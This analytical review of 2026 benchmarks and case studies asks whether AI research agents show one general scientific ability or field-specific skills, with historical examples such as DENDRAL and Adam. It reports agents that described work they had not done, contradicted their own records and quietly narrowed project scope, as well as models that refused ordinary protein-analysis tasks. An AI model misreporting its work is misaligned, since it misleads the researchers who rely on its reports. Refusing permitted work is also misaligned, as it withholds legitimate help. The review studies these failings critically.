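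So the ability to do this kind of task seems to be largely shared across domains, but the benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks. A paper qualified only if its main contribution included a machine-learning problem that a computer could score. Wang and colleagues excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory and papers that used machine learning only as a tool. Only about 200 of some 2,500 research articles passed these filters.

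In 45.5% of their successes, the agents had recast the scientific problem as supervised prediction, which means training a program on examples with known answers and using it to predict the rest. An agent that did this at the ponds would collect each pond's depth, temperature and weedkiller level and train a program to predict whether frogs live there. The predictions might be very accurate without explaining why the frogs had gone. Reasoning specific to the field accounted for only 8.3% of the successes. Supervised prediction is a skill that carries over between sciences, as Monte Carlo simulation did in the 1950s, but a benchmark that admits mostly prediction problems will make it look more general than it is.

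The agents did slightly better when they stayed close to the field's own methods. Runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper matched its result 37.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for other runs. Giving an agent the paper itself didn't help much, though. In a check of the tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 each paper and told it to reproduce the method. It came within 5% of the published result on 30 of the 90 tasks, whereas without the papers it had matched or beaten the published result on 33. This may be because published methods are often hard to rebuild in four hours, but it suggests that the agent's main problem on these tasks wasn't that it didn't know how specialists had solved them.

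Fifteen tasks drew on more than one domain, and the ten agents matched 28.0% of those papers, compared with 33.1% of the rest. A system that combined its skills poorly would struggle with such tasks, but the five-point gap amounts to less than one task in fifteen.

### Judging evidence in the life sciences

In a prediction task, an agent can measure its performance against a target. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without one. It includes 203 tasks in eight areas of the life sciences, ranging from genetic studies of disease to the stability of proteins. In 79 of them the agent had to decide whether data were fit to use, and in 102 it had to carry out an analysis that might contain a trap. In the other 22 it had to propose a hypothesis or explain why the evidence didn't support one.

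One trap concerns a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. The mark covers wide stretches of DNA, but the standard software looks for narrow peaks by default. It runs without an error message and produces a result that looks complete but breaks the wide stretches into pieces and underestimates how much DNA they cover. An agent can avoid the trap only if it knows something about this mark or checks whether the output makes sense.

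Eight agents took the test, and their overall scores ran from 39.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 78.1 for its much newer GPT-6 Astra. The most striking result was from GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 100 on checking protein data and 3.5 on analysing CRISPR screens, experiments that disable genes one at a time to find out which ones cells need. But the two tasks differ in kind as well as field, so the scores don't show that GLM-5.3 is good at one field and bad at the other. Showing that agents' strengths swap between the tasks would also require another agent with the opposite pattern.

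Huang and colleagues also point to large differences in scores within a field. In statistical genetics, for example, the eight agents averaged 77.4 on locating the regions of DNA associated with a disease and 32.8 on linking predicted gene activity to the disease. Huang and colleagues conclude that competence at one question doesn't automatically extend to another. But averages over all the agents show only that the second question was harder.

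Their best evidence is about rankings. For each measure, they ranked the agents separately in each of the eight areas and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every area ranks the agents in the same order and averages 1/8 if the rankings are random. With eight areas, the average rank correlation between two areas is approximately

$$\bar{r} = \frac{8W-1}{7}$$

which puts their results on the same footing as the correlations between test scores.

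| What the ranking measures | *W* | Average rank correlation between areas |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text processed in analysis tasks | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Conclusions in line with the strength of the evidence | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Noticing the problem in an analysis | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Getting the analysis right | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Accepting sound data as sound | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The agents that worked longest in one area also worked longest in nearly all the others, but accuracy carried over between areas much less reliably. Taken at face value, this favours separate abilities more than the correlations in *NatureBench* do.

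It is hard to know how far to trust this result. Each area has only 10 to 17 analysis tasks, and several agents were nearly tied, with GPT-5.6 Sol on 75.8 overall and Claude Opus 5 on 75.6, so one lucky task can change the ranking. There was only one sound data set per area, so the last row of the table consists mostly of ties. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ties and noise lower *W*. If each area's score had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation from 0.30 to 0.60. Rerunning the same agents on the same tasks would show how reliable the scores are.

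The agents shared some failures. They accepted sound data as sound in only 19 of 64 cases. In 126 of the 425 analyses in which an agent fully recognised the problem, the agent still drew conclusions that didn't properly reflect it. An ecologist would make the same mistake by noticing that a recorder was broken for a week and then reporting that the frogs were silent that week.

Huang and colleagues also added a small set of physics tasks on heat measurements and nuclear decay. In the life sciences, GPT-6 Astra had declined to offer a hypothesis in every eligible case where the evidence contradicted its stated expectation, but in the nuclear-decay tasks it followed the evidence. Its caution evidently didn't carry over to those tasks, although two areas of physics are too few to say why.

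Claude Fable 5 answered only 108 of the 181 tasks on data and analysis, and refused all ten data tasks on proteins. All eight other agents perfectly solved four of the tasks it refused. Safety filters that cover only some areas of biology could explain this pattern, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Counting refusals as failures would make the agent appear to lack ability in a field where it might do very well.

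### One way of working in eight domains

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents work as well as how often they succeed. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In some domains, the agent follows a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating a real atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. In others, it has to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit are connected. Planning a chemical synthesis backwards from the target molecule falls between these two kinds of task.

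Their headline result divides up the variation in success. They first had experts write questions for each domain, some on knowledge and some on reasoning, and estimated each model's ability from its answers. The probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is two units better has an 88% chance. They then used these abilities, along with the other conditions, to predict success on the research tasks. Of the variation their statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the combination of task environment and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

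Ríos-García and colleagues estimated reasoning ability separately for each model in each of the eight domains, so the 41.4% can't be read as the share that belongs to one general ability. The same figure could arise if models that reasoned well about circuits reasoned badly about ions. To test for one ability, they could give each model a single value for all eight domains and see how much worse the predictions became. Their results on knowledge do suggest gaps in particular fields. Two of the three models effectively lacked the knowledge needed to plan syntheses and to identify molecules from their spectra. The three models' knowledge was most similar in machine learning, which is well covered in training text.

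The scaffold's tiny share of the variation comes from a comparison of two similar scaffolds, both of which let the model act, read the result and act again. The tools belonged to the task environment and were the same for every agent, so the result doesn't show that a chemistry agent could do ecology without ecological tools. The shares also depend on the researchers' choice of models, which were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Ability would have explained less of the variation if the three had been closer in strength. None of them is among the strongest models any more, so their success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

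The study of agents' working habits may be less out of date. Ríos-García and colleagues broke each agent's written reasoning into steps, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and graphed which steps depended on which. In 68% of the runs the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised a belief in response to a contrary test result in only 26%. It tested one hypothesis in two or more independent ways in just 7%.

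A chemist identifying ions would test one possibility after another, whereas someone planning a synthesis would search through many routes. The agents' reasoning followed much the same pattern in both tasks. If that is right, these models had a single way of working, but it was a poor one. On the view that there is one general scientific ability, a scientist with good general judgement would change methods to suit the problem.

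The agents still adapted somewhat to the type of task. They ignored evidence in 82% of runs when following a procedure, 66% when planning syntheses, and 60% when they had to find something hidden. Ignoring a result is also less serious in a fixed procedure, where many outputs only confirm that a step has run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labeled the steps, although its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time in a sample of 25 runs. An agent may also take evidence into account without writing that it has.

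Their last experiment gave agents a head start by replaying the opening steps of an earlier successful run. When the task was to follow a procedure, one or two steps improved the success rate. For finding hidden structures and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they were given nearly the whole solution. Agents that need this much help probably lack more than familiarity with how the field does things, but the result doesn't show whether they lack knowledge of chemistry or the ability to reason.

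### Poor reasoning or missing know-how

Why agents fail matters for the three readings. If they mostly fail through careless reasoning, one improvement might help them in every science, but if they fail because they lack specialist knowledge, their makers may have to add it field by field.

In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 93 published papers and asked them to reproduce a key result from each. The agents used software from each paper's field, such as the simulators that engineers use to design antennas. The researchers then deleted the agents' output files, reran the agents' programs from scratch and marked only the new output. A paper counted as fully reproduced if the agent earned over 90% of the marks. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 papers (14%) and had an average mark of 59%. For 71 of the papers, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

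Average marks ran from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, which has only four tasks. Astra led in six of the twelve areas, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 led in three each. Wu and colleagues stress that no agent dominates in every area, but these three were nearly equal overall, at 59.1%, 58.0% and 58.2% respectively. If they were equally good in every area, luck alone would put one of them ahead in at least six areas about half the time. None of the other seven agents led in any area, although two were within seven points of Astra overall. If the areas required separate skills, one might expect an agent with a middling overall mark to lead in at least one.

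This is decent evidence that ability is shared, but 70 of the 93 tasks concern radio waves or light, so the range covered is narrower than the number of areas suggests. The two Fable models also refused 12 to 14% of the tasks, and their marks on those tasks come from another model, Claude Opus 5.

The agents earned an average of 63% of the marks for building a model of the experiment and 62% for running it, but only 43% for producing results that supported the paper's claim. Some of this gap arises because a mistake in the model usually spoils the results. But even when an agent earned at least 80% for both building and running, it fully reproduced the paper only 17% of the time.

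One task involved a device that passes light from a fibre into a chip. Astra's simulations all ran properly, but one showed less than 5% of the light getting through, and Astra scored only 41.9% for its results. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built the best model of the device, but a crucial simulation returned no valid number. Wu and colleagues recommend checking one case before running all 39 variants. That is sound advice in any science, but recognising that a figure of 5% must be wrong is easier with experience of such devices.

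In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of failure. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in nine branches of physics. For each task, an agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to review the literature, do the research and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and a second AI agent marks the paper against criteria the physicist wrote. Each of 22 models made three attempts at every task. The most successful, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%).

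The physicists then read through all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and labelled the causes of failure. An attempt could have several.

| Cause | Share of the 143 failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Missing the intuition of an expert | 34% |
| Weak use of the literature | 27% |
| Not following the instructions | 26% |

Mistakes in physics and gaps in textbook knowledge were less common. You and colleagues conclude that rigour and intuition are the main weaknesses. Nine of the 143 attempts were passes wrongly marked as failures, which the researchers discovered only by reading the attempts closely.

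In a typical case of weak rigour, the agent checked its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check was bound to succeed. Like Wylie's archaeologists, an agent may need knowledge of the field to find the assumption that its two methods share, so weak rigour may not be as general a failing as it sounds.

Intuition looks much more like a field-specific skill. In one task, agents asked to list the sources of error in an experiment with highly excited atoms left out the decay of those atoms, which an atomic physicist would think of at once. The agents failed because they didn't know decay mattered here, not because they had never read about it. Similarly, the builders of the TEA laser didn't know which parts of their own machines mattered.

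Some failures to follow instructions may also involve field know-how. A brief for a related task mentioned that the atoms were in a "nearest-neighbor-Rydberg-blockade regime", in which an excited atom stops its neighbours from becoming excited. The task's author meant that the reader should simplify the equations or discard some of the measurements, but the agents took the phrase as a description. You et al. report that in many such cases the task authors thought a human specialist would have understood. So the share of failures that involve field know-how may well be larger than 34%.

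The physicists labelled only one model's failures, all in physics, and there were too few tasks in each branch to compare branches. To find out whether the model's rigour is also weak in other sciences, specialists in fields such as ecology or economics would have to label its attempts at their own problems in the same way.

The closest study to such a comparison is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and other computational fields. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents could read these conditions. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions.

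Most of the papers, 114 in all, failed a basic check because the agent made claims it couldn't back up, usually by describing work it hadn't done or giving numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 and the others on none. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently and reduced the scope of projects without saying so. These failings are general, since recognizing that an experiment never took place doesn't require knowledge of the field. But every agent scored zero on the full set of conditions, so that score can't show whether strengths differ between fields.

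### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Range | Evidence on whether strengths carry over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 90 tasks in six domains | Agents good in one domain tend to be good in others | Nearly all the tasks suit machine learning |
| Huang and colleagues | 203 tasks in eight life-science areas | Rankings change considerably between areas | Several agents were almost tied |
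| Ríos-García and colleagues | Eight domains, mainly chemistry and materials | The same habits of reasoning appear in every domain | Three older models |
| Wu and colleagues | 93 tasks in twelve areas | The same three agents lead everywhere | 70 tasks concern radio waves or light |
| You and colleagues | 56 tasks in nine branches of physics | None, because there are too few tasks per branch | One science |

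The clearest conflict is between the first two rows. Noise in the rankings could account for much of it, but a difference between the tasks may matter more. In *NatureBench* the agent could submit an answer, see its score and try again, so an agent good at raising its score would do well in any domain. In *DISCERN* nobody told the agent whether its data were sound. Skill at optimising may carry over between sciences more easily than judgement about evidence. The chemistry system searches for better reaction conditions by improving a number, which it couldn't do at the ponds.

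The studies also differ on how often agents misunderstand what they have to do. Wang and colleagues traced only 3.1% of failures to misunderstanding, whereas 26% of Astra's failures in physics involved the instructions. The difference probably comes from the briefs. Each task in *NatureBench* states the format of the data, the measure of success and the form of the answer, while the reviewers of *FrontierPhysics* made sure that the brief left out whatever a competent researcher would be expected to know. An agent needs more field know-how when a task spells out less. Turning a research problem into a well-specified benchmark task therefore removes some of the need for that know-how, as Schunn and Anderson did when they put the six variables on the screen.

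Ríos-García and colleagues found the same habits in every domain, while Huang and colleagues say that judgement depends on the context. Both claims can be true, because the models could all ignore evidence often in every field and still rank differently from one field to the next. A shared failing also does not prove a shared ability, since two unrelated skills may both be weak.

None of these studies trained a model in one science and tested it in another, so they can't show whether scientific ability is one general ability or many overlapping skills. The environments that Ríos-García and colleagues built make that experiment easier, because they include the tasks, the tools and a way of scoring the agent's steps, which is enough to train a model on. Researchers could reward a model for taking account of evidence when it identifies molecules, then compare it with an unchanged copy on the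 hidden circuits, which require no chemistry. If the trained model also stopped ignoring its measurements of the resistors, using evidence would be a skill that carries over. If it improved only with molecules, even this basic part of scientific method would have to be taught again in each field.

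## The record of AI systems used in research

Scientists have tested AI systems on benchmark tasks, and since the 1960s they have also used them on problems whose answers nobody knew. The history of these systems shows how much knowledge of a field people had to build into them before they could do useful work there.

### DENDRAL's rules for chemical families

DENDRAL, a program that a group at Stanford University began in 1965, worked out the structures of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules in a sample with a beam of electrons and measures the masses of the fragments. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, recall that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who helped lead the project, wanted to identify compounds on Mars that were missing from catalogues.

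The core of the program was fairly general. One part could list every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms, and another could predict the mass spectrum of any molecule without rings. Together they could solve a problem by trying every structure and keeping those whose predicted spectra fitted the real one. But amines (compounds built around a nitrogen atom) with 20 carbon atoms have 14,715,813 possible structures, far too many to try.

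The group therefore wrote special rules for one chemical family at a time. In a ketone, for example, a carbon atom and an oxygen atom with a combined mass of 28 sit between two chains with masses *a* and *b*, so the whole molecule has a mass of *M* = *a* + *b* + 28. The electrons tend to break it on one side or the other of the carbon and oxygen, which leaves fragments with masses *a* + 28 and *b* + 28. These add up to

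$$(a+28)+(b+28) = M+28$$

so two peaks whose masses add up to 28 more than the whole molecule suggest a ketone. In the ketone 3-heptanone, the chains have masses of 29 and 57 and the molecule has a mass of 114. The peaks are at 57 and 85, which add up to 142. With rules like this, DENDRAL cut 254 possible structures for 3-heptanone to two.

*On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, reports that DENDRAL's most general methods and its specialised ones could differ in speed by a factor of 30,000. For an amine with 20 carbon atoms, the special rules left 1,284,792 candidates when the program had only the mass spectrum, and one when it also had magnetic resonance data. But DENDRAL was expert only in the chemical families for which somebody had written rules, and on most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse".

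The program's rules came from chemists. When Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry, saw an early version, he could tell how stupid it was. The programmers asked him, "What do you know about this problem that the program does not know?" Alan Duffield, from Djerassi's laboratory, then worked with the programmer Bruce Buchanan almost daily. Collins's laser builders also learned through personal contact, but the chemists' judgement ended up as explicit rules, so at least some of it could be written down, even though nobody had yet done so.

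Lindsay and colleagues concluded that a system performs well mainly because of its specific knowledge, and that a simple inference method is enough to apply that knowledge. They acknowledged that one success doesn't settle whether this is the better approach. In the same period, some researchers proposed the "big switch" hypothesis, which holds that a general problem-solver is an array of specialists with a switch for choosing among them. They pointed out that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. This hypothesis is close to the view that general capability consists of many separate skills.

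DENDRAL had such a switch, but it also defaulted to the general methods when no specialist was available. The group wrote another program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to produce rules for amines, alcohols, ethers and two families of sulphur compounds, so a person no longer had to write each specialist by hand. This is a small example of generality as the ability to acquire skills, although the theory covered only simple molecules in one kind of instrument.

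### Adam and Eve

Ross King's group took a similar approach to yeast. They wrote what biologists knew about it in formal logic, along with competing hypotheses about what its genes do. Their robot scientist, Adam, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, then revised the hypotheses' probabilities. For example, to find out which gene codes for a certain enzyme, a robot can grow yeast that lacks a candidate gene and test whether feeding it the enzyme's product restores normal growth.

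Adam's method of choosing experiments to separate hypotheses and then updating their probabilities would make sense in any science, but the rest of the system was specific to yeast. King argues that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent". Adam could not have considered that a broken thermostat was slowing the yeast's growth unless somebody had given it a way to express that idea.

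King's group then built Eve, which screened chemicals as possible drugs. Eve used the results of one set of tests to decide which compounds to test next, but people had set up the tests and chosen the targets beforehand. King regards Eve as the model for today's self-driving laboratories, which include A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, and SAMPLE, which designs and tests proteins. Each has its own robots, materials and range of permitted experiments. Engineers copied the design from drug discovery to other fields, but skill at screening drugs did not help any of these machines make a better catalyst.

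### Systems built on language models

Language models get much of their field knowledge from training text, so developers no longer have to write rules for every chemical family. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, runs on the company's Gemini models. Several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and enter them in a tournament, and the system then refines the better ones. Nothing in this procedure is specific to biology, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes the system as general purpose.

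Its developers, however, tested it mainly on three biomedical problems: finding new uses for existing drugs, finding new drug targets, and explaining how microbes resist drugs. Laboratory scientists tested some of the proposed leukaemia treatments on cells, with good results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such evidence shows only that the system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". Experts did some of the choosing, and King notes that Co-Scientist has no automated laboratory. We can learn little from these tests about how well the same tournament would rank ideas in ecology, where the agents might all overlook the same practical difficulty.

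The evidence of breadth is stronger for Kosmos, a system that starts from a dataset and an open-ended objective and works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). One agent analyses the data while another searches the literature, and they share a structured record of their findings. The system's seven reported discoveries come from metabolomics (the study of small molecules in living things), materials science, neuroscience and statistical genetics. Three reproduced findings that human researchers had already made but that Kosmos had not accessed during its run. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate.

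Kosmos's general parts are its two agents and their shared record. Collaborators in each field supplied the rest, including the data, and the paper's 37 authors have 20 affiliations between them. Kosmos also starts after someone has decided what to measure. At the ponds, it could look for patterns in the recordings, but an ecologist would already have chosen where to put the recorders.

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) analysed more than 50 systems and divided research into six stages, from reviewing the literature to producing a finished paper. Most systems were strong in only two or three stages. Systems for different sciences had similar designs within each stage, but generalised little from one science to another.

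Tools now supply some of the field knowledge. The virologist Laura Luebbert and her team asked several agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets. When the team added a conventional program written for that database, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The agents had lacked a very narrow skill, which a small tool could supply to any of them. Companies now provide many such tools. Claude Science, a research workbench from Anthropic, comes configured for four areas of biology and chemistry and gives access to more than 60 databases. This resembles DENDRAL's switch, but the program is far stronger at its default setting.

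### Neural networks against older methods

Some researchers suggest that AI is becoming a general scientific method, useful for analysing data in every field. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, tested this by collecting 2,507 published comparisons of two methods on the same task, from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. They compared three kinds of method: AI, meaning neural networks; traditional statistics, including other ways of learning from data, such as decision trees; and scientific computing, meaning calculations based on known mechanisms, such as weather simulations.

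In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced one of the older kinds of method.

| Result for the neural network | Against traditional statistics (825) | Against scientific computing (297) |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| More accurate but costlier | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Less accurate but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Less accurate and costlier | 23.6% | 7.4% |

If two methods were equally accurate, the one that needed less computation counted as better. Compared with statistical methods, the networks were on average 23% better but needed about ten times as much computation to run. Compared with simulations, they were on average 26% better and needed about 600 times less computation, though they were worse in many cases. One network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error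 was 22%, compared with 18% for the standard method. Another, which predicted how much heat spent nuclear fuel gives off, was less accurate than a statistical method and about 32 times slower to train.

The networks' success also depended on the field. They were more accurate and cheaper in 38.3% of comparisons in the Earth and space sciences, but in only 21.7% in what Manso and colleagues call the physical modelling sciences, which include physics, chemistry and materials science. This difference isn't due to the broad types of rival method. In both groups, about 55% of the rivals were statistical and 45% were simulations, so if networks did equally well in every field, the expected share in each would be

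$$0.55 \times 13.9\% + 0.45 \times 41.1\% \approx 26\%$$

Manso and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the fields, such as how easily a network can learn the patterns in the data and how good existing methods are.

The gap is probably real, but less certain than their significance test implies. The test gives odds of about 1 in 100,000 against a difference this large arising by chance, but it treats every comparison as independent, although the average paper supplied about nine. If results from the same paper correlate at 0.3, then nine comparisons carry much less information than nine separate papers would. The standard correction divides the sample size by

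$$1 + (9.35 - 1)\times 0.3 \approx 3.5$$

which reduces the gap from about four standard errors to about two. The mix of rivals is also the same only in broad terms, since a climate model and a quantum simulation of a molecule both count as scientific computing.

The ranking of fields changes if we consider only accuracy. In the life sciences, neural networks were more accurate and used less computing power in just 8.0% of comparisons, the lowest share of any group. But the counts imply that networks were more accurate in about 73% of life-science comparisons, compared with 69% in the Earth and space sciences and 53% in physical modelling. Researchers with plenty of computing power would therefore find neural networks more useful in biology than the headline figures suggest.

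These data end in early 2025 and concern methods of prediction, not AI scientists. The comparisons show that one family of techniques is useful in many fields, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem as long as those fields share some regularities. But researchers generally train a network for one task, so its success doesn't show whether one machine could do all the tasks. An AI scientist also doesn't have to use a neural network, and deciding when to use one may be a more general skill than any of the methods. The best results came from keeping the existing procedure and adding a network to part of it, which was at least as accurate and needed no more computation in 70% of 79 cases. But that sample is small, and the researchers had presumably looked for a part that a network could improve.

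### Three discoveries in 2026

The clearest evidence of breadth is that Anthropic's Claude models contributed to results in cryptography, biology and mathematics between July and November 2026, with people helping in different ways each time.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had withstood two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice would help an attacker, but didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found one. This reduced the expected amount of computation needed to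 break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic says this person advised only on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy dismissed the crucial idea too early, and another found a way to make it work. The scaffold was thus fairly general, and the person contributed little field-specific knowledge. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also credits Claude with helping to discover the attack.

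The same model sped up the best attacks of their type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. Claude at first resisted trying, saying there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher told it not to switch to an easier target and that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". During the three days in which Claude found its main idea, the researcher sent only three substantive messages. They contained no cryptography, but they did contain a judgement about which results were worth having, which King lists among the things people still do better than machines. People also did the checking, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality".

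The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude found a group of enzymes in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes come from viruses that infect bacteria and sit near repeated stretches of DNA like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), about 950 agents took part in the search, and human scientists did all the laboratory work.

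Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). The team had studied the enzymes for four years. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

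If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence about whether Claude can decide where to look. If the agents found the enzymes without help, they were not the first, but they had picked a target that specialists also thought worth years of study, which would be good evidence of biological judgement. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the agents' instructions and logs.

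On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

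This time the person working with Claude was an expert on the subject. Alpöge has said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is unclear whether someone without his training could have got Claude to the same point, as the operator did with HAWK. We also can't judge from the proof whether Claude would be good at choosing experiments, since mathematicians don't use experiments to establish their claims.

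The results differ in how easily people could check them. A computer can definitively test the attack on HAWK by running it and the proof by checking it in Lean. The AES attack would take too much computation to run, so the researchers had to check the reasoning, and finding out what the enzymes do will take laboratory experiments. An explanation of why frogs are vanishing from a valley would be harder still to check, because nobody can repeat the past season under different conditions. Claude's successes may therefore depend more on which problems can be checked quickly than on which sciences it understands.

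### Successes without a list of failures

These cases show that models from one company can contribute to several fields without the years of rule-writing that DENDRAL needed. But they don't come from one unchanged system, since the AES work used a different scaffold from the HAWK work and Anthropic developed its models further during the year.

We also don't know how often the models failed. Suppose a company tries 100 problems in each of ten fields, and its model has only a 2% chance of solving each one. The chance of at least one success in a given field is

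$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

so the company could expect to announce discoveries in eight or nine of the ten fields, although its model had failed 98% of the time. At $100,000 per attempt, this would cost $100 million. A company that could afford only ten attempts per field would expect successes in about two fields, so the breadth of the record would depend heavily on its budget.

Anthropic has reported some disappointments. In August, it said that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but that the attempt had produced a different new result, which Alpöge and a colleague examined. The company might not have mentioned the attempt without that result. It also reported that its gains against three other cryptographic algorithms were less than tenfold, but it did not say how many algorithms it had tried without progress.

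Protein design offers a better example of the results a complete record would contain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical for the field. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. If we had success rates like these for several models in several sciences, we could see whether the same models did best in all of them.

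Anthropic's staff also picked HAWK, AES and the search through DNA as the problems, and they would naturally prefer problems on which they expected Claude to do well. Choosing a bad problem is one way a scientist can fail, so a record in which people chose the problems overstates how much of science Claude can do.

Even a complete list of attempts would not distinguish one general scientific ability from many separate skills without accounting for differences in training. Suppose a model with one general ability would have a 50% chance of producing a record like Claude's, and a model with separate skills, trained heavily in cryptography, molecular biology and number theory, would have a 40% chance. By Bayes' rule, somebody who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of one general ability at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. A discovery in a field almost absent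 from the training text would be much stronger evidence of a general ability, but these three fields all have large published literatures.
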